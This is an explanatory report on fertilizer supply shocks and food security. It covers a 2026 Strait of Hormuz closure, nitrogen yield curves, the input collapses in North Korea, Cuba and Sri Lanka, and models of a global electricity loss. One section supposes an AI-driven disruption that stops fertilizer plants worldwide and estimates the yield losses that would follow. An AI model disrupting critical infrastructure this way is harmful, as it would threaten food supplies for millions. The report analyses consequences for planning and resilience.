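- Brazil imports almost all its fertilizer, 40 percent of it through the strait, and starts planting its main crop in September. Monaco and Schnitkey, in *The Iran Conflict and Fertilizer Markets*, therefore expected it to feel the effects before the United States.
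- India had enough for the crops it sows with the monsoon in June and July. Supplies for the winter season were uncertain because India buys both fertilizer and gas from the Gulf.
- East African farmers get about a third of their fertilizer from the Gulf and pay high transport costs on top.

Fertilizer has to arrive when the crop needs it, months before a shortage would leave anyone hungry. An Indian wheat farmer sows in about November, spreads nitrogen over the next two months and harvests in spring. If urea for that crop never arrives, the time to harm is six months or more. The time to repair looks much shorter, since the UN plan would need only a week or two to start, plus the voyage and inland delivery. Restoring the supply in March would still be too late for that wheat. Moreira da Silva made this point in October, when he said that farmers would miss the planting season without a deal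 in the next few weeks.

Farmers can go longer without phosphate fertilizer than without nitrogen fertilizer. Soil holds phosphate for years, so many fields can skip a season of it with little loss of yield. Most soils retain nitrogen from fertilizer much less well.

### How yields respond to less nitrogen

Agronomists describe the effect of nitrogen with a response curve, which plots yield against the amount applied. It rises steeply at first and flattens as the crop approaches the most it can use. An invented wheat field shows why this matters. Suppose that its yield in tonnes per hectare is

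Y = 4 + 0.04N − 0.0001N²

where N is kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. The field yields 4 tonnes with no fertilizer and at most 8 tonnes, at 200 kilograms.

| Nitrogen per hectare | Yield | Grain lost with the latest 50 kg cut | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 8.00 t | | |
| 150 kg | 7.75 t | 0.25 t | 3% |
| 100 kg | 7.00 t | 0.75 t | 12.5% |
| 50 kg | 5.75 t | 1.25 t | 28% |
| 0 kg | 4.00 t | 1.75 t | 50% |

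Removing the last 50 kilograms reduced the grain harvest by seven times as much as removing the first 50. A farmer who uses 200 kilograms can therefore cut a quarter of it and lose little grain, while one who uses only 50 loses much more for each kilogram cut. The difference is often smaller in practice, because poor soil, weak seed and lack of rain limit how much fertilizer can raise yields on many African farms.

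The curve also shows why a large rise in the price of urea can have a small effect on yield. A farmer who wants the highest profit stops adding nitrogen when one more kilogram would cost more than the extra grain is worth. With urea at $450 a tonne and wheat at $200, that point is about 175 kilograms on this field. If urea doubles to $900, the most profitable amount drops to about 151 kilograms. The farmer buys 14 percent less nitrogen and loses only 2 percent of the yield. If wheat also rises to $300, the farmer buys 5 percent less nitrogen and loses less than 1 percent of the yield.

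Something similar happened in 2022, when fertilizer prices rose 55 percent after more than doubling in 2021, according to World Bank figures in Caithness Business' *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* (2026). Yet world fertilizer demand fell by only a few percent, and IFPRI notes that average yields worldwide did not decline. High grain prices helped farmers pay for fertilizer, and Russian and Belarusian fertilizer reached markets by new routes. In Africa, however, farmers' fertilizer use fell by 25 percent from an already low level.

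In 2026 farmers lack one of those protections. The war raised the price of fertilizer but not of grain, because the Gulf exports little grain. FAO (2026) found that fertilizer became less affordable relative to crop prices for all four combinations of crop and region it examined, with the worst months between April and June. But nitrogen prices returned to normal sooner than many expected, and the lost supply was a modest share of the world total. If every farmer lost 9 percent of their nitrogen, the top of the range calculated earlier, yields on the example field would fall by a little over 1 percent.

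Much larger cuts have no precedent on a world scale, so estimates come from models. Ahvo and colleagues (2023), in *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more*, trained a machine learning model on the relationship between yields and farm inputs. When they halved all the inputs in the model, including fertilizer, pesticides and machinery, world maize production fell by up to 26 percent and wheat by up to 21 percent. Fertilizer accounted for the most drastic losses. At current harvest levels, losses of that size would total roughly 500 million tonnes, about a sixth of the world's cereals.

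Ahvo and colleagues found the heaviest losses in breadbaskets, the high-yielding regions that grow much of the world's traded grain. Farmers who use a lot of fertilizer lose less grain for each kilogram they give up, but halving their use removes many more kilograms. On the example field, it removes 100 of 200 kilograms and lowers the harvest by a tonne. A field that gets 18 kilograms, the average rate in Africa, loses 9 kilograms of fertilizer and about a third of a tonne of grain. Poor farmers would lose more grain for each kilogram of fertilizer than farmers in breadbaskets, and they have less to fall back on.

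The model is based on comparisons between places that use different amounts of inputs, not on observations of one place suddenly losing half of them. It also cannot show how farmers would adapt by changing crops or saving fertilizer for their best fields. The experience of North Korea, Cuba and Sri Lanka, which lost most of their inputs, is a better guide to a sudden collapse in a single country.

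### A large harvest and 45 million people at risk

On 4 December FAO forecast a world cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes for 2026, 1.7 percent less than in 2025. The forecast rose slightly while the strait was closed, from 2,982 million tonnes in late May (MercoPress, *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline*, 2026) to 2,999 million in November, which allAfrica's *Maroc* (2026) reported would be the second-highest on record. Most northern farmers already had their spring fertilizer ten days after the strait closed, so a good harvest in 2026 is a poor guide to the closure's eventual harm.

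In November Moreira da Silva warned that if farmers in different parts of the world kept missing planting seasons, "we may have 45 million people facing severe and acute food insecurity". He said the same shortage could push 30 million people into poverty. The 45 million figure is a projection that depends on the closure continuing, and it refers to acute food insecurity, not famine.

The forecast and the warning could both be right, because the food 45 million people need is too small a share of the world's cereal harvest for a forecast of the total to show whether they will get it. Feeding them entirely on wheat for a year, at 2,100 kilocalories a day, would take about 10 million tonnes. That is a third of 1 percent of the harvest, and less than the change in FAO's forecast between May and December.

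The people at risk are those with the weakest entitlement to food, meaning the least ability to grow or buy it. Moreira da Silva said Mozambique, Kenya, Sudan, Somalia, Nepal, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka faced very significant effects. Officials in Nepal told the UN that farmers could no longer afford fertilizer. Without it, a family that grows its own food loses part of its harvest, and if it has no money, it cannot buy grain from a record crop elsewhere. Families who buy their food are also exposed, because households in low-income countries spend around half their income on it, according to IFPRI. Higher fuel prices also reduce the amount of food an aid agency can deliver on the same budget.

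Sudan shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of fertilizer. Its finance minister told Moreira da Silva that food prices had doubled in six months, but the country is at war and would have a food crisis even with the strait open.

FAO expects world grain stocks to grow by 1.8 percent by the end of the 2026/27 seasons, but largely because wheat is piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where disruptions are holding back exports. That wheat raises the world's stocks-to-use ratio but doesn't reach people in importing countries such as Mozambique. Rice supplies are tighter. FAO expects world rice production to fall for the first time in four seasons, which it attributes to shrinking profits for growers and to El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall.

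The 2027 harvests will be the first real test of the closure's effect on food. High input costs are already discouraging farmers in the Northern Hemisphere outside South Asia from planting more wheat, and South Africa's maize area could shrink by about 10 percent, partly because of the weather outlook. American forecasters put the chance of a historically strong El Niño at 83 percent for October to December. If the 2027 harvests are poor, researchers will struggle to separate the effects of the fertilizer shortage from those of drought.

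### If AI stopped the plants themselves

The response to the 2026 closure depended on fertilizer plants elsewhere continuing to work, since China and the United States could export more and India could keep making much of its own urea. An AI-driven disruption that stopped plants in many countries would remove those alternatives at the same time. Governments whose plants still worked would probably keep the output for their own farmers, as China did before May. Supplies of the phosphate fertilizers DAP and MAP would also fall, because both are made with ammonia.

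Repair would also take longer. Ships could start leaving the Gulf within days of a deal, but IFPRI says a fertilizer plant usually takes five to eight weeks to restart after a shutdown, and can take several years if the structure is damaged. New ammonia plants take three to five years to build. Existing plants typically run at 85 to 95 percent of capacity when prices are high. If a third of them stopped and the rest went from 90 to 100 percent, the extra output would replace only about a fifth of the loss.

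The world's food loss would depend heavily on how long the plants were idle. The table applies the response curve to the example field at 175 kilograms of nitrogen, assuming farmers share the shortage equally and have no stored fertilizer.

| Share of the world's plants stopped | Duration | Loss of a year's nitrogen | Loss of yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 weeks | 5% | Less than 1% |
| One third | 1 year | 33% | 8% |
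| Half | 1 year | 50% | 15% |
| All | 1 year | 100% | 50% |

The eight-week stoppage would lose about as much nitrogen as a year without the Gulf's usual urea exports. It could do more damage than the table shows if it came just before planting, and almost none if it came just after. The year-long stoppages would be much harder to cause. Operators could run today's ammonia plants without AI advice, so a stoppage that long would require physical damage at many plants, the loss of their control systems, or a long shutdown ordered by governments. A worldwide loss of electricity would have the same effect and stop much else.

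Governments could ration the remaining nitrogen in the months before the first poor harvest. Cutting use first on the most heavily fertilized fields would save the most grain, but most of those fields are in countries that can outbid everyone else for fertilizer.

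## Losing farm inputs in North Korea, Cuba and Sri Lanka

A few countries have lost most of their fertilizer at once, though the world as a whole never has. North Korea and Cuba ran short of both fuel and fertilizer after 1990, when the collapsing Soviet Union stopped supplying them on easy terms, and Sri Lanka's government banned fertilizer imports in 2021. Farm output in North Korea and Cuba fell by a third or more, as did Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Only North Korea had a famine, and researchers still disagree about why.

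### North Korea's fuel, fertilizer and rations

North Korea depended heavily on farm inputs because its government wanted the country to feed itself from poor land. Only 17 percent of the land is arable, and the growing season is short. Farmers made up for this with electric irrigation pumps, diesel tractors and, in the 1980s, more than three times as much fertilizer per hectare as American farmers used, according to Noland's *Turning Back the Clock* (2024).

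North Korea's oil imports from the Soviet Union fell by more than 75 percent between 1990 and 1991. China became the main supplier, but total oil imports in 1996 were only about 40 percent of their 1990 level, according to *Fuel and Famine* (Williams, Von Hippel and Hayes, 2000). Farm diesel use fell even further, from at least 120,000 tonnes in 1990 to between 25,000 and 35,000 tonnes a year later in the decade, so tractors and other machines did 70 to 80 percent less work. The army still took 160,000 tonnes, only a fifth less than in 1990.

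North Korea made 80 to 90 percent of its own fertilizer from domestic coal, but the factories needed trains to bring the coal, the trains needed electricity, and the whole system needed Soviet spare parts. Output fell from at least 600,000 tonnes of nutrients a year to under 100,000 by 1995. For at least five seasons, farmers applied only 20 to 30 percent of the normal amount. Power cuts also left crops with about a quarter less water than they needed. Making ammonia from coal protects China from a cut in gas supplies, but it could not keep North Korea supplied with fertilizer while its railways and power grid were failing.

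North Korea's grain production dropped from 8 million tonnes in 1990 to 2.5 million in 1996. Williams and colleagues consider the fertilizer shortage the largest single cause of the lower yields. Floods added to the losses. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective*, up to 23 inches (58 centimeters) of rain fell in ten days in the summer of 1995, and satellite photos suggest that a quarter of the rice paddies were under water. More floods followed in 1996, and a drought in 1997.

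North Korea's food shortage began before the 1995 floods, which the Association for Asian Studies calls the immediate cause of the famine. The government launched a "Let's eat two meals a day" campaign in 1991. China cut its grain exports to North Korea in 1993 and 1994, partly because its leaders worried about high food prices at home. Noland regards that cut as the closest thing to a single trigger for the famine.

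Most North Koreans lived in towns and got their grain from the state as a monthly ration, which varied with household size and occupation. Trains carried the grain from farms in the southwest to industrial cities in the northeast, but by 1996 the country's freight traffic had fallen to about 40 percent of its 1990 level. The state also paid farmers very little. In a talk summarized in the Wilson Center's *How Did the North Korean Famine Happen*, the American aid official Andrew Natsios argued that farmers began hoarding grain when the state cut their own rations, and the ration system collapsed. Ration cards were valid only in a person's home town, so anyone who left to look for food lost their ration. By the middle of the decade the system no longer fed people outside the elite, and those who survived did so by foraging, bartering and buying food in mostly illegal markets.

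### Why the death estimates differ so much

*Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007) estimates that the famine killed 600,000 to 1 million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. The government's figure is 225,000 to 235,000. Natsios thought 2.5 to 3.5 million was about right.

The high estimates come largely from applying death rates from parts of the country to the whole. Natsios relied on death rates of 10 to 19 percent in towns and regions whose records outsiders could see. If those places were among the worst hit, his estimate is far too high. Refugee surveys have a similar weakness, because many refugees came from the hard-hit northeast.

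Goodkind and West (2001), in *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, found that two sets of mortality statistics contradicted each other. They therefore used less direct evidence, a 1998 malnutrition survey and the pattern of deaths in China's famine of 1958 to 1961, to estimate 600,000 to 1 million famine deaths between 1996 and 2000. Other researchers count different years. They also have to estimate how many people would have died anyway, which is hard because most famine victims die of disease.

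The most credible estimate is 600,000 to 1 million extra deaths, although nobody can check it against complete records. Over three years in a population of about 20 million, that is roughly 0.3 to 0.5 extra deaths per 10,000 people a day. The IPC famine threshold of 2 applies to areas, not to whole countries, and a national average this high could include towns well above it.

### Cuba's lean years

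Cuba's oil imports from the Soviet Union and then Russia fell from 13.3 million tonnes in 1989 to 1.8 million in 1992. Fertilizer imports dropped by roughly three quarters. Cuban farms relied on both because they had specialized in large plantations of single crops (Perfecto 2009, *The transformation of Cuban agriculture after the cold war*). By 1994 farm output was 54 percent below its 1989 level, according to SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace*. Sugar and tobacco output fell most, so production of food for Cubans probably fell by less. But Cuba also imported about half its food, as *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances* notes, and it could no longer afford as much.

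Surveys in Havana and the city of Cienfuegos found that daily intake fell 36 percent, from 2,899 kilocalories in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993, according to *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*. The 1993 figure is below the IPC manual's minimum for adequate intake, 2,100. Surf Wiki's *Special Period*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives a smaller drop, from 3,052 to 2,099 by 1993.

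Adults in Cienfuegos, Cuba, lost 5.5 kilograms on average between 1991 and 1995, according to Franco, Bilal and colleagues in *Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden*. They were eating less and walking and cycling more, because buses and cars had hardly any fuel. An epidemic of nerve damage broke out in 1993, and more people died of infectious diseases. But the age-adjusted overall death rate declined slightly between 1980 and 1996. This trend was fitted over sixteen years, so it could hide a bad year or two, but a famine would have shown up in Cuba's death records, which are nearly complete.

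The Cuban government rationed what it had. The bread ration fell to 80 grams a day, about 200 kilocalories, and blackouts lasted up to 20 hours, according to Cuba Platform's *The Special Period*. Farmers went back to plowing with oxen. Franco and colleagues stress that daily life did not break down. People still went to work and school, and the health ministry continued its regular monitoring.

Cuba's farm reforms and urban gardens probably sped up its recovery, but most of these changes came too late to explain how Cubans got through 1993, the worst year for calories. The government turned most state farms into cooperatives that year, and in 1994 it let farmers sell their surplus at market prices. Botella-Rodríguez describes a wider shift from growing export crops to replacing imported food. The vegetables people planted on vacant lots in Havana also contained little energy, though enthusiasts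 for organic farming often credit urban gardens with Cuba's survival.

### Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban

On 6 May 2021 Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertilizers and pesticides. The president presented the ban as a move to organic farming that would protect people's health. But the government was also running out of foreign currency, and fertilizer imports cost about $400 million a year. *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2023) describes the currency shortage as the most pressing reason for the ban.

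*Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems* (Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu, August 2021) warned that Sri Lanka's yields would fall and its food import bill would rise. Companies rushed to make compost, but there was never enough material. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025) added up the country's actual and potential organic fertilizer and found no scenario in which it supplied enough nitrogen for rice and the main plantation crops. When the government tried importing organic fertilizer, it turned away the first large shipment, 99,000 tonnes of seaweed compost from China, over concerns about microbes.

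Within four months of the ban, fertilizer imports were down by more than 99 percent, though farmers had some old stock and some smuggled fertilizer. Rice yields in the next main season fell by 32 percent according to satellite estimates and 36 percent according to official data, while farmers surveyed in 11 districts reported losing over half. The full-year harvest of paddy (unmilled rice) dropped from 5.15 to 3.39 million tonnes (Dullewe 2024, *Impact of fertiliser ban*). On the example wheat field described earlier, losing a third of the yield would take a nitrogen cut of nearly four fifths. Shortages of pesticides and fuel also contributed to the rice losses.

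After months of protests, Sri Lanka's government lifted the ban on 24 November 2021. That did little for the crop already in the ground, and fertilizer was slow to return because world prices were at record highs, the government had stopped subsidizing farmers' purchases, and importers could not get the foreign currency to buy it. In May 2022 the country defaulted on its debts.

Foreign loans then paid for the urea. India lent $55 million for 65,000 tonnes, according to Sri Lanka's Ministry of Finance. ThePrint reported that India agreed to ship it despite its own ban on urea exports. The World Bank financed about 133,500 tonnes more (World Bank 2022). Together, the two loans paid for urea containing about 91,000 tonnes of nitrogen, slightly more than the higher of two estimates by Drechsel and colleagues of what Sri Lanka's rice needs in a year.

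Imported rice replaced part of the lost harvest. Sri Lanka normally grows nearly all its own rice, but imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 in 2021, mostly in November and December, according to Global Press Journal. Another 472,000 tonnes arrived in the first half of 2022, only 45,000 of it as food aid. The lost harvest would have yielded about 1.2 million tonnes of milled rice, so those six months of imports replaced around 40 percent of it.

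In mid-2022, 6.2 million people in Sri Lanka, 28 percent of the population, were moderately food insecure and 66,000 severely so, according to the *FAO/WFP Crop and Food Security Assessment Mission* (2022). *Food crisis in Sri Lanka likely to worsen amid poor agricultural production*, from the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), reported that food prices had risen 90 percent in a year and that more than 60 percent of families were eating less. The debt crisis caused much of this hardship and would have done so without the ban. FAO's *GIEWS Country Brief* (2023) reported that hunger was declining by June 2023, and that year's harvest recovered to 4.51 million tonnes.

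Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban probably didn't even save foreign currency. In an economic model by Ghose and colleagues, it reduced fertilizer imports by $11.5 million and farm exports by $137.7 million.

### Why only North Korea had a famine

| | North Korea | Cuba | Sri Lanka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs lost | 70 to 80% of fertilizer and at least 70% of farm diesel, for years | Most oil and fertilizer, for years | Nearly all fertilizer imports for several months, then a slow recovery |
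| Food lost | 69% of grain output by 1996 | About 36% of calories eaten by 1993 | 34% of the rice harvest |
| People's condition beforehand | Government already cutting consumption | Well fed | Mostly adequate, but the economy was failing |
| Rationing | Collapsed outside the elite | Kept working | Little; most people bought food at market prices |
| Trade and credit | Shut out of lending since a 1975 default | US embargo, but still exported sugar and nickel | Open to trade, short of dollars |
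| Outside aid | Sought in earnest only in 1995 | Little | Loans and food aid within months |
| Government response | Told people to eat less | Shared out the shortage, later allowed markets | Reversed the policy after protests |

Three countries that differ in several ways at once are too few to separate all these explanations, but comparing them can rule some out. The size of the input loss doesn't explain why North Korea starved and Cuba did not, since Cuba's loss was about as large. The size of the food loss explains more. North Korea's 1996 harvest would have provided under 1,200 kilocalories per person a day even if everyone had shared it equally and no grain had gone to waste. Imports and aid added to that, but Cubans averaged about 1,860 in their worst year.

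The communist governments of Cuba and North Korea both rationed food, so rationing alone explains little of the difference in outcomes. Cuba's ration system still had food to distribute and could reach people, while North Korea's relied on farmers who had no reason to hand over their grain and on trains that often did not run.

Cubans could also lose more weight than North Koreans before they were in danger. Someone who starts out well fed can tolerate losing 5.5 kilograms, but North Korea's government had been trying to reduce food consumption since the 1980s. Sri Lanka's shortage was too brief to show how long people there could have endured it.

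All three governments were short of foreign currency, but they differed in whether anyone would lend to them. Sri Lanka got World Bank money within months of defaulting, whereas North Korea had never joined the bank or the International Monetary Fund. Vietnam also lost Soviet support. Noland points out that it responded with market reforms and built up its exports, which pay for imports, and that North Korea could have done the same.

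### A failure of supply or of distribution?

In a talk published by the Carnegie Council as *Famine in North Korea* (2007), Haggard and Noland argued that "it was politics, not economics, at the root of the famine". They have good evidence. The government responded to the shortage by telling people to eat less, and waited until the famine was under way before seriously asking for help. The state set rations partly by occupation, and when rations failed, people's access to food depended on what they could buy or barter.

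The argument that supply failed rests on the physical losses. Williams and colleagues estimate that the harvest of about 1999, at 3.8 million tonnes, was a million tonnes below the minimum for subsistence, which implies that the country needed about 4.8 million. The 1996 harvest was barely half of that, so even the fairest distribution could not have fed everyone.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Noland accepts that the loss of inputs caused farm output to fall, and Williams and colleagues trace the energy crisis to long-term policy failures. By Williams and colleagues' estimates, buying the missing fertilizer and farm diesel on the world market would have cost about $170 million to $270 million a year, or roughly $9 to $14 per person. A government that had stayed creditworthy or built up exports could probably have afforded this. So political choices did most to turn the shortage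 caused by the loss of inputs into a famine.

That conclusion holds only because the rest of the world had fertilizer, diesel and grain to sell. If every country had lost its farm inputs in 1991, a better North Korean government could not have ended the country's shortages by buying these goods abroad.

### If no country could help another

Most of what helped Sri Lanka would be gone in a worldwide loss of inputs. Loans would not help if there were no urea to buy, and India would be unlikely to exempt Sri Lanka from its export ban if its own farmers had no urea. Exporters would more likely act as China did in 1993, when it decided to keep its grain at home. Without imports, Sri Lanka's 2022 rice harvest would have provided about 1,030 kilocalories per person a day, down from about 1,560 the year before, and the country would also have lost the wheat it buys abroad.

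On paper, Cuba would have been in even more trouble. If half its food came from abroad, its farms supplied about 1,450 kilocalories per person a day before the crisis and presumably less afterwards. Cubans ate more than that in 1993, so the country must have kept importing food or eaten more of its own sugar. It still produced about 4 million tonnes of sugar that year, which contained more energy than its 11 million people could have eaten, and exported most of it. Unlike Sri Lanka's tea and rubber, an export crop such as sugar can help feed people when trade stops. However, people cannot stay healthy on sugar alone because it contains no protein or vitamins.

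Rationing would still work without foreign help if the government had enough food and could move it. Farmers could also still use working animals and hand labor, though a country that has replaced its oxen with tractors cannot breed and train new oxen in a season. Well-nourished people could live off their body fat for a while. Political pressure would achieve less than it did in Sri Lanka, where the government had caused the shortage with a ban it could end by decree.

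Governments would still decide who got the remaining fuel and fertilizer. In the late 1990s North Korea had about 300,000 tonnes of diesel a year, and its farms needed 140,000. It could have fully supplied them and had slightly more than half left for the army and everything else. Sri Lanka, which imported most of its fertilizer, would have had much less to allocate.

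## A worldwide loss of electricity and industry

The largest loss of farm inputs that researchers have modelled starts with a worldwide power failure. If electricity stayed off in every country, factories everywhere would stop making fertilizer, pesticides and diesel at once, and no government could buy them abroad. Such an event, called a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, has never happened, so estimates of its effect on harvests and trade come from models. The evidence on how fast engineers restore power comes from much smaller blackouts.

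### What stops without electricity

Some services fail within 24 hours of losing something they depend on, while others last for days or months, as Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, point out. For food, the order would be roughly this, though the timings are inferences and would vary a good deal by place:

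- Within hours, card payments and phone networks start to fail, and shops close or accept only cash.
- Within a day or two, taps run dry where electric pumps supply the water. Water towers and backup generators delay this a little.
- Within days, chilled and frozen food spoils. About 70 percent of American food passes through refrigeration at some point, according to Modern Farmer's *Is Your Refrigerator Running?* (2014).
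- Within days or weeks, trucks run out of fuel, because oil wells, refineries and filling stations all need power. Flour mills stop immediately, but people notice only when the flour already in shops is gone. They can boil whole wheat if they have something to burn.
- Within one growing season, crops that depend on powered irrigation pumps fail or shrink.
- From the next planting season, farmers run short of fertilizer and pesticides, and later of diesel.

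Each failure also makes the grid harder to repair. Engineers need phones, fuel and spare parts, all of which depend on electricity. Denkenberger and colleagues describe how a blackout could stop the deliveries engineers need to restore power.

The first months would be most dangerous in cities. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) simulated a loss of electricity in the United States with a model that links the grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. They checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. In the model, a cyberattack that took weeks or months to repair caused large drops in food consumption, but the country could probably still have provided enough calories for everyone if people shared food equitably. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse that took a year to recover from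 could have caused famine. Americans would be unlikely to share food equitably without rationing, which would have to be run without phones or computers.

### A model of the harvest

For the harvests that follow, the main estimate comes from Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They compared places that use many inputs with places that use few, and calculated what yields would be if the inputs disappeared. The method has five steps:

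1. They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometers across. For each cell they collected the yield of wheat, maize, rice or soybeans around 2010, the nitrogen and pesticides that farmers applied, the share of irrigated land, and the climate and soil. They had no world map of farm machinery, so they inferred it from how farmers till the soil.
2. They dropped cells with less than 100 hectares of the crop. This removed 44 to 72 percent of the data points, depending on the crop, but only about 2 to 3 percent of the harvest.
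3. For each crop, they fitted a formula to 80 percent of the remaining cells and kept the other 20 percent to test it.
4. They replaced today's inputs with the amounts they expected after the catastrophe, and used the formula to predict the new yield in each cell. Where it predicted an increase, they assumed no change.
5. They averaged the losses, giving more weight to cells that grow more food.

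The formula has this form:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + terms for climate and soil

Because the formula predicts the logarithm of the yield, the effects of losing several inputs multiply. For wheat, cutting nitrogen use from the highest level in the data to the lowest reduces the predicted yield by 45 percent, and doing the same with pesticides reduces it by 39 percent. A field that lost both would keep 0.55 × 0.61 of its yield, or 34 percent. This is how some regions can lose up to 75 percent of their yield even though losing any single input would reduce it by less than half.

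Moersdorf and colleagues modelled two phases. In the first year, farmers ration what is left in storage. After that, they have only their own animals and the water that reaches the fields without powered pumps.

| Input | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertilizer | About 12% of normal | None |
| Pesticides | About 10% of normal | None |
| Machinery | As today, running on stored diesel | None |
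| Manure | Only from working cattle | Only from working cattle |
| Irrigation | Only without electric or diesel pumps | Only without electric or diesel pumps |

Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farms get the stored diesel and essential transport gets the gasoline, which is generous because heavy trucks, freight trains and ships also mostly run on diesel. The world stores about 147 million tonnes of diesel, measured as oil equivalent, and farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. If transport took half of the stored diesel, farms would have about two thirds of what they need for the first year.

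| Crop | Loss of yield in the first year | Loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybean yields hold up well at first because the plants take nitrogen from the air, but they fall heavily when the machines stop. Rice yields fall little further in the second phase, probably because much of the loss comes from irrigation failing in the first year.

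North America and Oceania lose the most, about 30 percent of their harvests of these crops in the first year and 48 percent later. Europe and South America lose about 25 percent at first and 44 percent later. Over both phases, losses average 32 percent in Asia and 26 percent in Africa. Most African countries lose less because their farmers use fewer inputs. The hardest-hit areas, such as Central Europe, could lose up to 75 percent.

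In a rough calculation weighted by crop, the later losses come to about 45 percent of the world's cereals, leaving about 1,650 million of today's 3,000 million tonnes. If people ate all of it, including the grain that now feeds animals, and wasted none, it would provide about 1,870 kilocalories per person a day. Soybeans, root crops and other foods would probably raise the total above the IPC's minimum of 2,100. The world could therefore, in theory, just about feed itself after losing its industry, but much of the grain would be in places like the American Midwest, far from the people who needed it in cities like Lagos and Dhaka.

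### How far to trust the harvest figures

The formula fits the data moderately well. Moersdorf and colleagues measured the fit with McFadden's ρ², where 0 means that climate, soil and the inputs add nothing to a model that predicts the same yield everywhere. On the test cells, the formula scored 0.32 for soybeans, 0.36 for wheat, 0.40 for rice and 0.47 for maize. Moersdorf and colleagues call 0.2 to 0.4 an excellent fit, but that rule of thumb comes from research on how people make choices, not from crop science. The test was also fairly easy, because the test cells were picked at random and many probably lie beside cells used to fit the formula.

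The formula implausibly predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent if farmers used no pesticides, which Moersdorf and colleagues attribute to possible flaws in the data. It also overestimates yields where they are already low. That makes the small losses in Africa less certain than the large ones in Europe, especially because missing data forced the researchers to leave out many African cells.

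Because of its shape, the formula may also underestimate how much food the last of the fertilizer would produce. On the example wheat field used earlier for the Hormuz closure, 12 percent of the usual nitrogen adds 11 percent of a full harvest, but in the fitted wheat formula it adds only about 4 percent. Rationing the remaining fertilizer carefully could therefore save more food than the model suggests.

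Most of the omissions suggest larger losses. Moersdorf and colleagues left out differences between crop varieties because no world map of them was available, and many modern varieties grow best with plenty of fertilizer and water. Maize is the most exposed because most farmers buy hybrid seed each year, and grain saved from a hybrid crop usually yields less. They also left out farmers' knowledge of older methods, feed for working animals and the movement of refugees, and assumed that people could make and distribute enough hand tools. An earlier estimate they cite was a 60 percent loss, based on the assumption that yields would return to pre-industrial levels.

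At the model's ratio of one working animal for every 5 hectares, the four crops would need roughly 140 million cattle. The world has about ten times as many, but most have never pulled a plow, and there are not enough harnesses or trainers.

Countries that have lost industrial inputs provide a partial check on the model. North Korea kept some fertilizer and diesel but still lost 69 percent of its grain output, partly to floods. Sri Lanka's rice yields fell by about a third, roughly what the model predicts for rice without any industrial inputs, even though Sri Lankan farmers still had some. Neither country is typical, but both cases suggest that the estimated loss of 35 to 48 percent is too low.

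### What the losses would do to trade

Countries that import much of their food would lose some of those imports as well as part of their own harvest. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) estimated the lost imports in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*. They corrected 2022 data on trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans so that grain passing through a third country counted as coming from where it grew. They then reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields, using the second-phase losses from Moersdorf and colleagues. For example, a country whose yields fell by 30 percent sold 30 percent less to each of its customers. They assumed that importers would not find new suppliers.

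In this model, most countries lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports. Wheat imports typically fall slightly less, by 20 to 30 percent, but some African and European countries lose 40 to 60 percent. China, Turkey, Indonesia and Egypt lose the most in tonnes. Egypt is in a particularly bad position because, according to Moersdorf and colleagues, it would also suffer heavy maize losses along the Nile, where farmers depend on irrigation. Russia overtakes the United States and Canada as a wheat exporter because its farmers use less fertilizer.

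A worldwide loss of electricity and industry would affect every exporter, so importers could not turn to a country that had a normal year. The same researchers also modelled a nuclear war that darkens the sky. That scenario ruined some exporters, left others nearly untouched, and disrupted trade more than the loss of electricity did. They caution, though, that the loss of electricity could be worse once its effects on transport and industry are included.

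Jehn and colleagues describe their result as the minimum change to expect, because they assumed that governments would keep exporting in proportion to their harvests. A government whose own people were short of food would probably serve them first. Suppose a country grows 100 units of grain, uses 70 at home and exports 30:

| Loss of harvest | Exports if they fall in proportion | Exports if home use comes first |
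|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 20 |
| 20% | 24 | 10 |
| 30% | 21 | 0 |
| 45% | 16.5 | 0 |

If a country meets its normal domestic use first, the share of exports it loses equals the harvest loss divided by the share of the crop it normally exports. For a country that exports 30 percent of its crop, a 10 percent harvest loss removes a third of exports, and a 30 percent loss removes all of them. With second-phase losses of 35 to 48 percent, most exporters would have nothing left to sell unless they cut their own consumption. Some could do that by feeding less grain to animals. Their governments would then decide whether to export the grain saved, and governments have often banned exports in much milder shortages.

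Losing one or two large exporters can also break up the rest of the trade. When Jehn and colleagues removed the most active exporters from their network one by one, the network collapsed once 10 to 20 percent of these countries were gone.

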